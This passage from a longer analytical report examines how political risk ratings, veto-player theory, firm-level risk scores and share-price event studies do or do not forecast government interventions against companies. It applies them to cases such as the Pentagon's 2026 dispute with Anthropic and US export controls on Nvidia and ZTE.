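Minor (1994) extended the count to 1992, found that the decline had continued, and judged a return of expropriation unlikely in the near future. Kobrin thought seizures had declined because governments wanted control of companies, and by the late 1970s they had enough regulatory power to get it without seizing them. If he was right, a falling count of seizures is weak evidence of how much pressure governments put on firms.

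### Veto players

A second line of theory concerns who can stop a government. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change policy, such as a second chamber of parliament. Witold Henisz, a management scholar, built a measure of political constraints that runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how many veto players a country has, which parties control them and what they want.

A stripped-down version of the reasoning shows why extra veto players make sudden change less likely. Put each player's preferred policy at a random point on a line, and put the current policy at another random point. The players can all agree on some change only if the current policy lies to one side of every preferred point, because then a step towards them suits everyone. With n players there are n + 1 points on the line, and the current policy is equally likely to be in any position among them. The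 chance that it sits at one of the two ends is

2 / (n + 1)

A single player can always make a change. With two players the chance of a change is 67%, with three it is 50% and with four it is 40%, so each extra player lowers the chance by less than the one before. Two players who always want the same thing, perhaps because one party controls both, count as one.

Graham, Johnston and Kingsley (2015), in *Even Constrained Governments Steal*, argue that this makes strongly constrained governments safer for investors only against expropriation, the most visible kind of taking. They compare it with transfer restrictions, which are rules that stop a foreign company from converting its profits into hard currency and sending them home.

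In their model, a government that breaks its promise to an investor expects political damage of ρ × c, where ρ is the chance that other bodies notice the breach, regard it as a breach and act on it, and c is the damage if they do. Both are high for a seizure, which makes headlines and frightens domestic business owners, and low for currency rules, which are technical and hurt mainly foreigners.

In a hypothetical example, a seizure is worth 100 to the government and has an expected cost of 80 (ρ = 0.5, c = 160), for a net gain of 20. A currency restriction is worth 40 and has an expected cost of 24 (ρ = 0.2, c = 120), for a net gain of 16. The government therefore chooses the seizure. If tighter constraints raise both expected costs by half, the seizure costs 120, which is more than it is worth, while the restriction costs 36 and still yields a net gain of 4. The government then imposes the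 restriction instead.

Argentina used both expropriation and currency rules. In April 2012 it took 51% of the oil company YPF from Repsol, a stake worth about $10.5 billion. Graham and colleagues estimate that by January 2013 its currency rules were bringing in roughly $225 million a day, enough to exceed the value of the Repsol stake in about 47 days.

They tested the theory on developing countries, using ratings from Credendo, a large political risk insurer. An increase of one standard deviation in political constraints was associated with a fall of about 0.6 standard deviations in expropriation risk and a rise of 0.04 in transfer risk, which is close to zero. The difference between the two effects is only just statistically significant (z is about 2.0, calculated from their published figures). According to the journal version, Graham, Johnston and Kingsley's *Even Constrained Governments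 Take* (2018), transfer restriction has replaced expropriation as the most widespread and costly violation of investors' property rights.

A weakness of this test is that Credendo's ratings are an insurer's opinion of the risk, and an insurer may well rate a country as safe because it has strong institutions. If so, the link between constraints and low risk would partly reflect how analysts think. *Measures of Political Risk* (2016) similarly criticizes perception-based measures in general as tautological, because finding that managers invest less where they perceive risk does not show where the risk comes from.

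Better evidence comes from counts of what governments did. *Covert Confiscation* (2023), a study of expropriations in developing countries between 1960 and 2014, found that more constrained regimes tended to choose less direct and overt methods. This also fits Kobrin's explanation, and it is probably the finding in this literature most relevant to AI labs.

### What the tools measure

The International Country Risk Guide (ICRG), published by the PRS Group, is the rating academics use most. Its analysts score each country on twelve components, including corruption, ethnic tensions, the role of the military in politics and the stability of the government. The "investment profile" component is the most relevant here, and covers expropriation, the reliability of contracts, taxes and the freedom to send profits home. The scores depend largely on the analysts' judgement.

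The Economist Intelligence Unit's political instability index averages fifteen indicators of a country's underlying vulnerability and economic distress. It is meant to measure how much social protest threatens a government. An AI lab, by contrast, is at risk from a government secure enough to act against it.

A rating is hard to use until somebody turns it into money. Bekaert, Harvey and colleagues (2014), in *Political risk spreads*, give the conversion. Suppose a project will pay an amount CF next year, the normal discount rate is r, and there is a probability p that a political event will wipe out the payment. The project is worth CF(1 − p)/(1 + r) today. An investor can get the same value by leaving the payment alone and discounting it by an extra rate s, and the two methods agree when

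s = p / (1 − p)

A 10% chance of losing everything therefore calls for an extra return of 11.1%. The same formula can be run backwards to estimate the probability of loss from the premium. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Sophisticated use of political risk insurance* describes a sample power project in Ghana for which a commercial model gave a country risk premium of 6.30%, or 2.23% with political risk insurance. If the whole premium paid for the chance of total loss, those figures would imply probabilities of about 5.9% and 2.2% a year. In practice the premium also covers other dangers, such as natural disasters. Similarly, Bekaert and colleagues found that political risk accounted for only about a third, on average, of the extra interest that developing countries pay on their dollar bonds.

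Insurers also hold the best records of actual losses. Arel-Bundock, Peinhardt and Pond (2020), in *Political Risk Insurance*, assembled more than 5,000 contracts that the US Overseas Private Investment Corporation (OPIC), a government insurer, had issued since 1961, together with every claim. Because the data include contracts under which nothing went wrong, they can be used to estimate how often claims occur. Investors have filed nearly 300 claims since 1970, or very roughly one for every 17 contracts. No comparable rate can be calculated for frontier labs, because the record includes only interventions that happened.

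All of these tools rate countries or investments in them. A country rating gives Anthropic the same score as any other US company.

### A score for each firm

*Firm-Level Political Risk* (Hassan, Hollander and colleagues, 2019) is the main attempt to measure political risk for individual firms rather than whole countries. Most companies listed in the United States hold a conference call with analysts every quarter. The team collected 178,173 transcripts of these calls from 7,357 firms between 2002 and 2016 and measured how much of each call dealt with political risk.

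They first needed a way to recognise political talk. They took every pair of adjacent words from an American politics textbook and from political news, then set aside the pairs that also appeared in non-political material such as an accounting textbook and recordings of everyday conversation. The remaining pairs include "the constitution" and "public opinion". The score for a call then works like this:

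1. Find each political word pair in the transcript that occurs within ten words of "risk", "uncertainty" or a synonym.
2. Give each one a weight according to how often the pair appears in the political texts.
3. Add up the weights and divide by the total number of word pairs in the call.

Without the weights, a call of 7,500 word pairs that contained 15 such political pairs would score 0.2%.

The method makes mistakes, such as giving one of the twenty highest scores to a call that had nothing to do with politics. But the average score across firms has a correlation of 0.82 with a newspaper index of economic policy uncertainty. Firms with higher scores also have more volatile share prices, invest and hire less, and lobby more. When a firm's score on one political topic rises by a standard deviation, the probability that it lobbies on that topic in the next quarter rises by 11% of its average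 level.

Changes across the whole economy explained 0.81% of the variation in these scores, changes across whole sectors explained 7.50%, and the remaining 91.69% was specific to the firm. Hassan and colleagues acknowledge that some of this must be measurement error, but the firm-level part was still associated with differences in investment and lobbying after they controlled for sector and date. They suggest that managers may worry less about politics in general than about drawing regulators' attention to their own company. If so, a country rating misses most of the political risk that matters to any one firm.

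The scores measure the risk that managers and analysts perceive, which may differ from the real risk, and they exist only for companies that hold public calls. Anthropic was privately owned when the Pentagon and the Commerce Department acted against it in 2026, so it had no score. Nvidia would be a better subject. Its executives had discussed export controls on many calls before the H20 licence requirement of April 2025, so a high score would have been justified, but the score would also have been high for years beforehand.

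### Ratings against later losses

People sold political risk ratings for a long time before Howell and Chaddick made the first serious attempt to check them in 1994. They compared ratings from three systems, produced by *The Economist*, BERI and Political Risk Services (now the PRS Group), with claims that American investors had filed with OPIC for losses between 1987 and 1992. Twenty years later, Bekaert and colleagues knew of no other published paper that had tested ratings against OPIC losses.

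The design was sensible but had little data behind it. Few countries produce a claim in any five-year period, and many investors never buy insurance. A 2007 follow-up at the University of Johannesburg could correlate the ratings with losses from only 14 countries. With 14 data points, a correlation must exceed about 0.53 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so a moderately useful rating could easily fail and a poor one could pass by chance.

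Howell and Xie (1996), in *Asia at risk*, returned to two of the three systems, testing the *Economist* and BERI models on Asian countries. They concluded that a model based on theory forecasts better than one without, and thought that existing models could be useful after some revision. Howell (2014), in *Evaluating Political Risk Forecasting Models*, was more critical, although he had been a senior adviser to the PRS Group. He wrote that few of the many ratings on sale focus on forecasting, and that few deal with particular industries or companies.

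Bekaert and colleagues ran the most thorough test, which consisted of two experiments on the ICRG. In the first, they took the earliest OPIC claim from each of 20 countries and compared the country's rating over the preceding four years with the average for emerging markets. The ratings were already worse than average and were getting worse as the event approached. This is encouraging, but the experiment leaves out countries whose ratings fell without a claim following, a flaw it shares with any list of interventions that starts from the event and looks back.

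The second experiment avoids that flaw. The team searched English-language news about 43 countries from 1987 to 2011 and calculated the share of stories in each country and year that mentioned political trouble for investors. They sorted the trouble into three kinds, and the previous year's ICRG rating was a statistically significant predictor of all three.

A country with many such stories in one year tends to have many in the next, so a rating can appear to explain more than it does just by reflecting this persistence. The team therefore repeated the analysis with a correction for it.

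| Kind of news | Variation explained by last year's rating | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Government actions against investors | 21% | 1% |
| Harm to particular companies | 30% | 2% |
| Wars, unrest and insurgency | 34% | 5% |

The first column shows that ratings are decent at separating troubled countries from calm ones. The second suggests they are very little help in predicting when a country will change. Government actions, the category closest to an abrupt intervention, have the lowest figure in both columns. Bekaert and colleagues compare the ratings to credit ratings, which predict that a portfolio of junk bonds will have more defaults than a portfolio of safe ones but are not much good at predicting whether a particular bond will default.

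The Arab Spring was a harder test, and the ratings did badly. In October 2010, weeks before the uprisings began, the PRS Group ranked Egypt 32nd and Tunisia 93rd for political risk among 140 countries. The Economist Intelligence Unit's index for 2009–10 ranked Tunisia 134th out of 165, slightly more stable than the United Kingdom. The ratings gave customers no advance warning of the Tunisian revolution, though one surprise doesn't refute a set of probabilities, since unlikely events sometimes happen.

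### What carries over to an AI lab

Eight of the ten abrupt interventions that governments made in the AI industry between 2023 and 2026 came from the United States, Italy and South Korea, which no ratings agency treats as dangerous for investors. This is partly because the labs and their customers are concentrated in rich countries, and a fair test of the ratings would have to allow for that. Six of the ten hit a foreign company, such as DeepSeek in Italy or Meta in its attempt to buy Manus, which sounds like the situation the ratings were made for. Still, a forecaster who ranked governments by the ICRG would have focused on the wrong ones.

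The obsolescing bargain also applies less well when a government has no local assets to seize. A chatbot company's servers, staff and model weights are elsewhere, so a local regulator can usually do no more than cut off its access to local users. The company therefore loses much less than a mine owner would, and the regulator has less to gain by holding out. This may help explain why several of the blocks were short.

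Not every veto player gets a say before every government action, so strong courts and a divided legislature may protect an American lab from its own government less than veto player theory implies. A new law needs the House, the Senate and the President, which gives a 50% chance of some agreed change in the simple model above. An export control letter needs only the Commerce Department, at least on the department's own reading of the law, so n is close to one for that instrument, however many veto players the constitution provides. Forecasters should count the people who can block a particular order before it takes effect, rather than rely on the country's overall score.

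Courts enter the calculation later, through ρ, because an official who expects a judge to strike down an order quickly has less reason to issue it. The split between the two courts over Anthropic's designations made section 4713 easier to use than section 3252. The argument of Graham and colleagues implies that officials who want to act against a lab will now prefer section 4713, export control letters or a private request, just as constrained governments elsewhere prefer currency rules to seizures. This prediction can be tested, and the request that OpenAI stagger its release of GPT-5.6 already looks like a case of it. The theory can therefore help predict the form of an intervention, even if it helps little with the date.

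### The Pentagon dispute as an obsolescing bargain

Vernon's theory fits the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic better than it fits the other cases. Anthropic started with a strong bargaining position because, for a time, Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. The government accepted limits on how it could use the model, much as a country with no mining engineers accepts a foreign company's terms.

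The Pentagon's alternatives to Anthropic then improved. In July 2025 it signed agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI of the same size as Anthropic's. Days before Anthropic's February 2026 deadline, xAI accepted the "all lawful uses" clause for classified work. OpenAI reached an agreement within hours of the ban, although it said its contract kept limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. By then the military could get a frontier model even if Anthropic refused.

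But this case differs from Vernon's account in two ways. In his account, the company has sunk its money and can't leave. Here the Pentagon was partly stuck, because its contractors had built Claude into their systems. Vernon's theory also assumes that governments want to keep the asset and take a larger share of it. The threat to use the Defense Production Act fits this, but Hegseth chose to exclude Anthropic, which is closer to firing a contractor than to seizing an asset.

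A forecaster using the theory would also have expected pressure on every lab with a Pentagon contract, and Hegseth's January order on the clause did apply to all of them. Anthropic differed from the others by refusing. To forecast which firm the government would act against, an analyst therefore had to judge how each company would respond, which depends more on its leaders' convictions than on anything risk analysts usually score. In this case the evidence was public, because Anthropic's terms had always included the two limits.

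A lab can win back some bargaining power by releasing a better model, which a mining company can't do. The National Security Agency and NASA reportedly used Mythos weeks after the ban, which looks like an example. If the theory is right, a lab's exposure should rise when its rivals catch up and fall when it pulls ahead, so a forecaster could track its lead from month to month. But this wouldn't have helped forecast the June 2026 directive, which hit Anthropic's newest and strongest models. A lead that makes a lab harder to replace can also make its products more alarming to security officials.

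### How much a ranking is worth

At its best, political risk analysis would have put Anthropic near the top of a list of exposed American labs at the start of 2026. Anthropic had a large government customer, a public disagreement over terms, and rivals ready to take over the work. Even without dates, such a list can help customers decide which suppliers need a backup and insurers decide whom to charge more. It can also help forecasters decide which firms' news to read closely, which is especially useful when an intervention comes only a week or two after the first public warning.

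The main argument against political risk analysis is that even an accurate annual rating gives little guidance about when a government will act. Suppose an analyst correctly finds that one lab's risk of an intervention is 20% a year when the average is 10%. Few of the tests above suggest that ratings can do this well for a single firm. Spread evenly over the year, the higher risk raises the chance in any given month from about 0.9% to 1.8%, which is too small a difference to persuade anyone to move their systems to another model in a particular month.

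Another limitation is that political risk assessment was built for foreign investors. Howell describes it as working backward from their insurable losses and specifically excluding those of domestic investors. OPIC insured American companies' investments abroad but did not insure them against action by their own government. As a result, there are decades of claims involving foreign governments but no comparable record of what firms lose to sudden action at home, so nobody can check a domestic ranking the way researchers checked the ICRG.

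## Do share prices show sanctions and bans coming?

There is only weak evidence that a threatened company's shares fall before a government announces a ban. Forecasters could treat such a fall as a warning, because investors who misjudge the risk lose money. Share prices also change every second, while a political risk rating may change a few times a year. Shares do fall once the US government announces an export restriction, and four studies estimate the loss for American suppliers at between 2% and 3.5%. But in the ten trading days before the announcement, the average movement is so small that chance could easily explain it.

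Share prices are also harder to use for AI labs, because OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu were all private companies when governments acted against them. Of the ten abrupt interventions in AI between 2023 and 2026, only the H20 and Manus cases affected companies with listed shares (Nvidia and Meta).

### How an event study works

An event study compares a share's actual return with the return it would probably have had without the event. A researcher does this in five steps:

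1. Pick an estimation window, a stretch of ordinary trading before the event. Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025), in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, use the period from 120 to 20 trading days beforehand.
2. Use that window to estimate how the share normally moves with the market. The usual "market model" is a straight line, in which expected return = α + β × market return. A β of 1.2 means that the share tends to rise 1.2% when the market rises 1%.
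3. Pick an event window around the announcement, which is day 0. For each day in it, subtract the expected return from the actual one. The difference is the abnormal return.
4. Add up the abnormal returns to get the cumulative abnormal return, or CAR.
5. Test whether the CAR is larger than the share's ordinary ups and downs would produce.

Many researchers now replace the market model with one that also accounts for differences between large and small companies and between cheap and expensive shares, but the logic is the same.

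An imaginary chip supplier has an α of zero and a β of 1.2, and its main customer goes on the Entity List on day 0.

| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.2% | −0.4% |
| 0 | −1.0% | −1.2% | −4.2% | −3.0% |
| +1 | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.8% | +0.2% |

The CAR is −3.2%. Suppose this share's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 1.5% on ordinary days. Over three days the standard deviation is 1.5% × √3, or 2.6%, so a fall of 3.2% is only 1.2 standard deviations. Statistical significance usually requires about two, so a loss of this size at a single company can't be distinguished from ordinary variation.

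Researchers get round this by averaging over many companies. With 50 suppliers whose abnormal returns are unrelated, the uncertainty in the average shrinks to 2.6% / √50, or 0.37%, and the same fall is 8.7 times that. But suppliers' returns are related. About a third of the American suppliers that Liu and colleagues identified make semiconductors, and dozens of suppliers lost the same customer when Huawei went on the Entity List in May 2019. Liu and colleagues therefore use a test with a correction that grows with 1 + (N − 1)ρ, where N is the number of companies and ρ is the average correlation between them. In the example, a correlation of 0.1 multiplies the variance of the average by 5.9 and cuts the ratio from 8.7 to 3.6. The result is still significant, but the 50 companies provide much less information than 50 unrelated ones would.

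A long event window captures leaks and slow reactions to an announcement, but also unrelated news. Zhang (2019), in *US-China Trade Tensions in a Supply-Chain Connected World*, studied how the share prices of 1,397 Asian companies with Chinese business partners reacted to news of the trade war. She used a three-day window, from the day before an announcement to the day after, to allow for early leaks and the time difference between Asia and America. Shares in suppliers to Chinese firms fell by up to 0.38 percentage points more than shares in companies with other kinds of links. Zhang left out the dates on which tariffs took effect, since investors should already have priced them in when the government announced them.

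### A mild event or an expected one

Partial anticipation is the part of an event's effect that is already in the price before the announcement. Suppose a share is worth V if there is no ban, a ban would cost it L, and investors think the probability of a ban is p. Before the announcement they will pay V − pL. Afterwards they will pay V − L. The fall on the day is the difference:

fall = (1 − p)L

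A 3% fall could therefore reflect a 3% loss that came as a complete surprise, a 10% loss that investors had thought 70% likely, or a 30% loss that they had thought 90% likely. The price alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases, because the fall depends on both the size of the loss and how likely investors had thought it was.

An outside estimate of p solves the problem. *How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies* (Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2011) proposes taking it from a prediction market. A contract that pays $1 if the ban happens and trades at 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%. Dividing the observed 3% fall by 1 − 0.70 gives the full loss of 10%. If news makes an event more likely but not certain, the divisor is the change in its probability.

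Their main example is the US presidential election of 2004. Between 3pm and 5pm on election day, leaked exit polls cut George W. Bush's chance of re-election by about 30 points on a prediction market, while the S&P 500 share index fell about 0.7%. Dividing 0.7% by 0.30 implies that a certain victory for his opponent, John Kerry, would have lowered the index by 2.3%. As the results came in that night, Bush's chance rose 65 points and the index rose 1.3%, which implies an effect of 2.0%. The average estimate across all half-hour periods was 2.1%, with a standard error of 0.5%.

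Snowberg and colleagues then worked out what a researcher might have found without the prediction market. They combined nine reasonable event windows with three reasonable guesses at Bush's chances beforehand (30%, 50% and 90%). The 27 estimates ranged from −7.5% to +12.8%, and only one was 2.1%. Even with the guess fixed at 50%, three of the nine windows gave the wrong sign.

Adding more events doesn't necessarily remove the error. An earlier study of elections from 1928 to 1996 gave the Republican candidate a 50% chance every time and found no significant difference between the parties, with an estimated effect of 1.3%. When Snowberg and colleagues used betting odds from the time instead, the estimate rose to 3.0% and became significant. Wrong priors add noise, which pulls the estimated effect towards zero. The same presumably happens when researchers pool dozens of sanctions and treat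 them all as surprises, although some had been in the newspapers for months.

The remedy does not work for sudden interventions that nobody has thought of, because nobody runs a market on them. A prediction market could have supplied p for the export control directive against Fable 5 in early June 2026 only if somebody had imagined the directive and written the question. If nobody has, it is reasonable to set p close to zero and treat the whole fall in share price as the loss. The method is most useful for interventions with a long public build-up, such as the H20 restrictions, and even then it depends on the prediction market being accurate.

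### What suppliers lost

Most event studies of export controls look at the target's suppliers, because most targets have no usable share price, while American suppliers have long price histories. Liu and colleagues identified 670 Chinese companies and institutions on the US Entity List. Of these, 60 were on mainland China's stock exchanges, and only 46 of those were already trading when the US added them to the list.

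*Do Targeted Trade Sanctions Against Chinese Technology Companies Affect US Firms?* (Allen, 2021) found that sanctions cut suppliers' risk-adjusted returns by 2.2%, and that suppliers with stronger ties to the target lost more. *Stock market reaction to global supply chain disruptions* (Jacobs, Singhal and Zhan, 2022) studied one case, the April 2018 ban on US firms selling to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker.

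Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied the largest sample, in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a New York Fed staff report whose findings are labelled preliminary. Their sample covers the Entity List and two other Commerce Department lists, one of military end users and one of companies whose use of American goods officials could not verify. They estimated normal returns from 150 to 50 days before each announcement and added up abnormal returns from 10 days before to 20 days after. Liu and colleagues, whose draft is marked "very preliminary", measured returns from five days before the announcement to five days after.

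| Study | Companies | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| Allen | US suppliers of sanctioned Chinese technology companies | −2.2% |
| Crosignani and colleagues | 156 US suppliers, 250 supplier events, 2010–2022 | −2.5% |
| Jacobs and colleagues | US suppliers of ZTE, 2018 | −3.33% (median) |
| Liu and colleagues | US suppliers of companies on the Entity List | −2.70% |
| Liu and colleagues | Chinese suppliers of companies on the Entity List | +3.48% |

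The four estimates for American suppliers agree well, but they are not fully independent, because the big listings, especially Huawei's, weigh heavily in any such sample. Crosignani and colleagues put the average loss at $857 million per supplier and the total at $130 billion.

It is fairly clear that the export controls caused the falls, because the losses follow the business ties. Jacobs and colleagues found bigger falls among suppliers that depended more on ZTE for revenue, a fall of just 0.40% among the suppliers' own suppliers, and no significant fall among ZTE's non-American suppliers. ZTE's competitors gained 1.34%. China Daily reported that on the day of the ban Acacia, an American maker of optical parts, fell 36%, while its rival Lumentum fell 9%. NeoPhotonics, another optical supplier, told investors that ZTE accounted for about 1% of its revenue directly and perhaps 3% through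 other customers. The average loss of 2% or 3% therefore includes a few very large ones. The gain for Chinese suppliers also fits this explanation, since investors apparently expected them to win the orders that the Americans lost. Liu and colleagues report in a later poster that American suppliers lost 2.93% over a window of ten days on either side. The poster still gives a gain of exactly 3.48% for Chinese suppliers, although the window is almost twice as long, which is another reason to wait for a finished paper.

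The ZTE case also shows how hard it is to interpret the end of a ban. When the government reversed course four weeks later, American suppliers gained 1.56%, less than half of what they had lost. That could mean lasting damage, or it could mean that investors had expected the reversal and already bought back in. But other companies also gained, which complicates both explanations. Non-American suppliers, which hadn't lost significantly from the ban, gained 1.72% from its reversal. ZTE's competitors gained 1.35%, although they had also gained when the ban began. One likely explanation is that investors took the reversal as a sign of easing tension between the US and China, which would lift companies with no stake in ZTE.

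The falls in share prices may not have matched later losses. Crosignani and colleagues found that affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 7.1% relative to similar firms. Bai and Li, in *Navigating Targeted Sanctions*, followed 545 American suppliers and comparable firms around Huawei's listing and found no significant overall effect on profitability. Companies that began supplying Huawei after the restrictions outperformed their peers by 4 to 5 percentage points in return on assets. The two studies cover different sets of listings and measure different things, so both could be right. But if researchers can't agree on the loss L years afterwards, a forecaster has little basis for inferring the probability p from a share price before the event.

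The targets themselves lose far more. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, compared the accounts of 149 companies on the Entity List with those of similar Chinese firms from 2012 to 2024. Listing cut revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%, but had no significant effect on solvency. The researchers conclude that listing usually shrinks companies without putting them out of business. That conclusion is less secure because the sample includes only companies with at least three years of accounts after listing, which excludes any that collapsed sooner. Annual accounts are also published far too late to serve as a warning.

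### The days before the announcement

Crosignani and colleagues provide the most useful test of whether investors saw the announcement coming, because they report the days before it separately. Suppliers' cumulative abnormal return was −0.6% from day −10 to day −1 (95% confidence interval −1.5% to +0.3%) and −2.7% from day −10 to day +2 (−3.8% to −1.5%). Nearly all of the detectable fall therefore came with the announcement.

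The partial-anticipation formula gives a rough estimate of how likely investors thought the listing was on the eve of the announcement. If the total loss was 2.7% and 0.6 percentage points of it came early, they gave the listing about a 22% chance. The interval around the early loss allows anything from complete surprise to a loss of 1.5 points, which implies a 56% chance. This range treats the 2.7% as exact, but a more careful calculation wouldn't narrow it much.

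Crosignani and colleagues found that the cumulative return became significantly negative on day −1 in a three-factor model, but not until day 0 in a five-factor model. A result that depends on the model is weak evidence of a leak, and a one-day lead would hardly be useful.

Average price falls also can't show whether insiders traded. If officials had leaked one listing in five and kept the other four secret, the average fall before a listing would be much the same as if investors had given every listing a 20% chance. To find informed trading, researchers would have to check each event for unusual bets against particular suppliers.

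Entity List documents give the date a listing takes effect, but Liu and colleagues found that news reports usually appeared 1 to 13 days earlier. A study that used the effective date as day 0 would show shares falling for up to two weeks before the event, as if investors had foreseen it, when they were only reacting to the news. Liu and colleagues avoided this by looking up the earliest report for each listing by hand.

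A ten-day window may also start too late. The US Justice Department unsealed its indictment of Huawei in January 2019, and the Commerce Department added the company to its Entity List in May. An investor who took the indictment as a warning would have sold suppliers' shares months before the window opened. Charges don't always come first, though. The Commerce Department put Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory chip maker, on the list on 30 October 2018, two days before the Justice Department unsealed charges against it.

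Some slower indicators do move early. Bai and Li cite research that found that American investment in a country tends to fall before sanctions on it and often returns once they are in place. They also cite Webb (2020), who found that threats of sanctions against China made the shares of exposed American firms more volatile. Both findings suggest that companies and investors sense a growing risk, but a forecaster can't use them to predict which company the government will choose or in which week.

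A forecaster watching one share has a harder job than a researcher averaging over 250 events. The imaginary supplier's shares have daily noise of 1.5%, which adds up to 4.7% over ten days, so they must fall by more than about 9% to stand out. If a ban would cut the company's value by 20% and investors' estimate of its chance rises from zero to 30% in those ten days, the shares drop 6%, which is too little to distinguish from noise. The fall would stand out only if investors put the chance at nearly one half.

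Even a visible fall is usually a false alarm. A year has about 25 ten-day trading periods, and chance alone would produce a fall of that size in 2.5% of them, or about 0.6 times a year. If a company faced an intervention every two years and its shares fell visibly before half of those interventions, there would be 0.25 real warnings a year, and only about 28% of the alarms would be real. This estimate is generous, because few companies face interventions that often and real share prices have more extreme days than the calculation assumes.

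### Targets with share prices

A target's own shares should give a stronger signal than its suppliers' shares because the target loses much more, but trading in them is often suspended when the price would be most informative. Caixin Global's *ZTE Assesses Impact of Newly Imposed U.S. Sanctions* (2018) reports that ZTE suspended trading in its Hong Kong and Shenzhen shares on 17 April 2018, as news of the seven-year ban spread. When trading resumed in June, the Hong Kong shares fell by about 40% in a day. By then the US had agreed to lift the ban in return for a large fine, so the fall reflected the damage from the ban, the cost of the settlement and two months of other news.

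ZTE's shares also fell by more than 9% in August 2019, after the US barred federal agencies from buying its equipment (KrASIA's *ZTE stock plummets more than 9% after US government tech purchase ban*). Congress had ordered the ban and set its starting date a year earlier, so in theory investors should already have priced it in. Perhaps they had doubted that the administration would follow through. But the 9% figure is not adjusted for the wider market's movement, and the trade war was pushing down Chinese shares generally that week.

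Nvidia is the best example among listed AI companies, and its share price gave almost no warning of the restrictions on its H20 chip. The first press reports of possible restrictions came at the end of January 2025, in the same week that Nvidia lost 17% in a day because DeepSeek's cheap model had alarmed investors. On 9 April, the day the government privately told Nvidia about the licence requirement, the shares rose by almost 19%. The S&P 500 rose 9.5% that day after President Trump paused most of his new tariffs. Nvidia's shares tend to move about twice as much as the market, so their abnormal return was close to zero.

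Nvidia's shares fell about 7% on 16 April, the first trading day after it disclosed the requirement. The market fell 2.2% that day, so with a β of 2 the abnormal return was a little below −2%. That somewhat understates the effect, because Nvidia is a large part of the index and its news helped pull the market down. The price alone cannot show whether investors thought the restriction mild, had expected it since January, or both.

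China's crackdown on private tutoring in 2021 is the strongest case of a price moving early. TAL Education's shares fell from about $90 in February to about $20 before reports of the new rules spread on 23 July. That day TAL lost about 70% of its value in New York, and New Oriental lost more than half. The rules, published the next day, banned companies from making a profit by teaching school subjects. In dollars, TAL's earlier slide was roughly five times as large as the final crash. Other bad news hit the sector in those months, so the rules don't explain the whole slide. Still, investors who took officials' public complaints about tutoring seriously had plenty of time to sell. The ban was the last step of a long public campaign, which makes it closer to the Manus case than to the June directive.

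When the targeted company is private, researchers can sometimes study the share prices of its rivals and owners instead. *What Parties Does TikTok Exclusion in the USA Harm?* is an event study of how markets responded between 2019 and 2024 to moves towards a US ban on TikTok, the video app owned by the private Chinese company ByteDance. Shares in large technology platforms rose when a ban became more likely, and shares in small companies stayed flat. Bai and Li describe a similar study of the 2020 order against WeChat, the messaging app of the Chinese company Tencent. Companies with significant Tencent ownership had average abnormal losses of $1.5 billion.

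The same method works badly for Anthropic. In March 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* put Amazon's and Google's stakes in the company at about 10% each. If Anthropic lost $75 billion of its value, each of them would lose $7.5 billion. That is less than 0.4% of its own value of over $2 trillion, and its shares move by more than that on most days.

### A contract on Anthropic's value

Traders could bet on Anthropic more directly through Ventuals, a site that offers a perpetual future on the company's valuation. A perpetual future is a contract with no fixed expiry date that tracks the price of something its holder doesn't own. This one settles when Anthropic goes public. According to Astral Codex Ten, the valuation implied by its price was about $550 billion before the Pentagon's announcement of 27 February 2026, fell to about $475 billion afterwards, and returned to about $550 billion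 within a day or two.

The fall was $75 billion, or 14%. The loss that it implies depends on how likely traders had thought the designation beforehand:

| Probability before the announcement | Implied full loss | Implied value with no threat |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $75 billion | $550 billion |
| 25% | $100 billion | $575 billion |
| 50% | $150 billion | $625 billion |
| 80% | $375 billion | $850 billion |

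A probability of zero is hard to believe after 11 days of public warning. So is 80%, because it implies that traders would have valued Anthropic at $850 billion without the dispute. The middle rows are more plausible, but choosing between them is guesswork without a contract on the designation itself. The fall does show that traders had not fully priced in the announcement.

The formula doesn't fit the rebound because it assumes that L stays fixed. Read literally, Hegseth's post of 27 February would have cut Anthropic off from Amazon and Microsoft, which supply much of the computing power it needs to train and run its models. L shrank as traders accepted Anthropic's narrower reading of the law. Astral Codex Ten guessed that the company would lose government contracts worth about 5% of its business and perhaps another 5% from contractors, and traders on another contract gave the designation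 only a 28% chance of surviving. If value is proportional to business, the expected loss is 28% of 10% of $550 billion, or about $15 billion. That is too small to detect in a contract that had just moved by $75 billion in both directions.

Publicity from the dispute could also have hidden a loss. Claude climbed from 120th in Apple's App Store in January to first that weekend. If traders thought the publicity was worth $15 billion, the price would return to where it started even though the harm from the designation remained.

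The price of another contract recovered less. On Polymarket, a large prediction market, the chance that Anthropic would reach a valuation of at least $500 billion in 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then rose to 83%. Astral Codex Ten takes both contracts as evidence that the designation did not much worry traders. But the Polymarket price regained only half of its loss, so traders there seem to have expected some lasting damage, or at least to have become less certain of the outcome.

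One advantage of the Ventuals contract over an ordinary share was that it kept trading through the weekend. Trump posted his order on a Friday, 13 minutes before the New York Stock Exchange closed, and Hegseth posted after the close. The June directive also came on a Friday, in the evening. A share would have had little or no regular trading after these announcements until Monday.

The two contracts are better evidence that some traders were surprised on 27 February than of how much the designation affected Anthropic's value. In a thin market, a few traders can move the price a long way. Anyone who thinks a listed company's shares are too cheap can buy and hold them, but a trader who thought Anthropic's contract was too cheap had to put up collateral and wait for a stock market listing with no fixed date. Traders on such sites also often borrow to increase their bets. When the price drops,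 the site sells their positions automatically, which pushes the price down further until buyers return. This forced selling would produce a sharp fall and a quick recovery over a weekend, even if nobody's view of Anthropic had changed much. A forecaster therefore shouldn't put much weight on a figure such as $75 billion.

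## How accurate are forecasting tournaments and prediction markets on policy questions?

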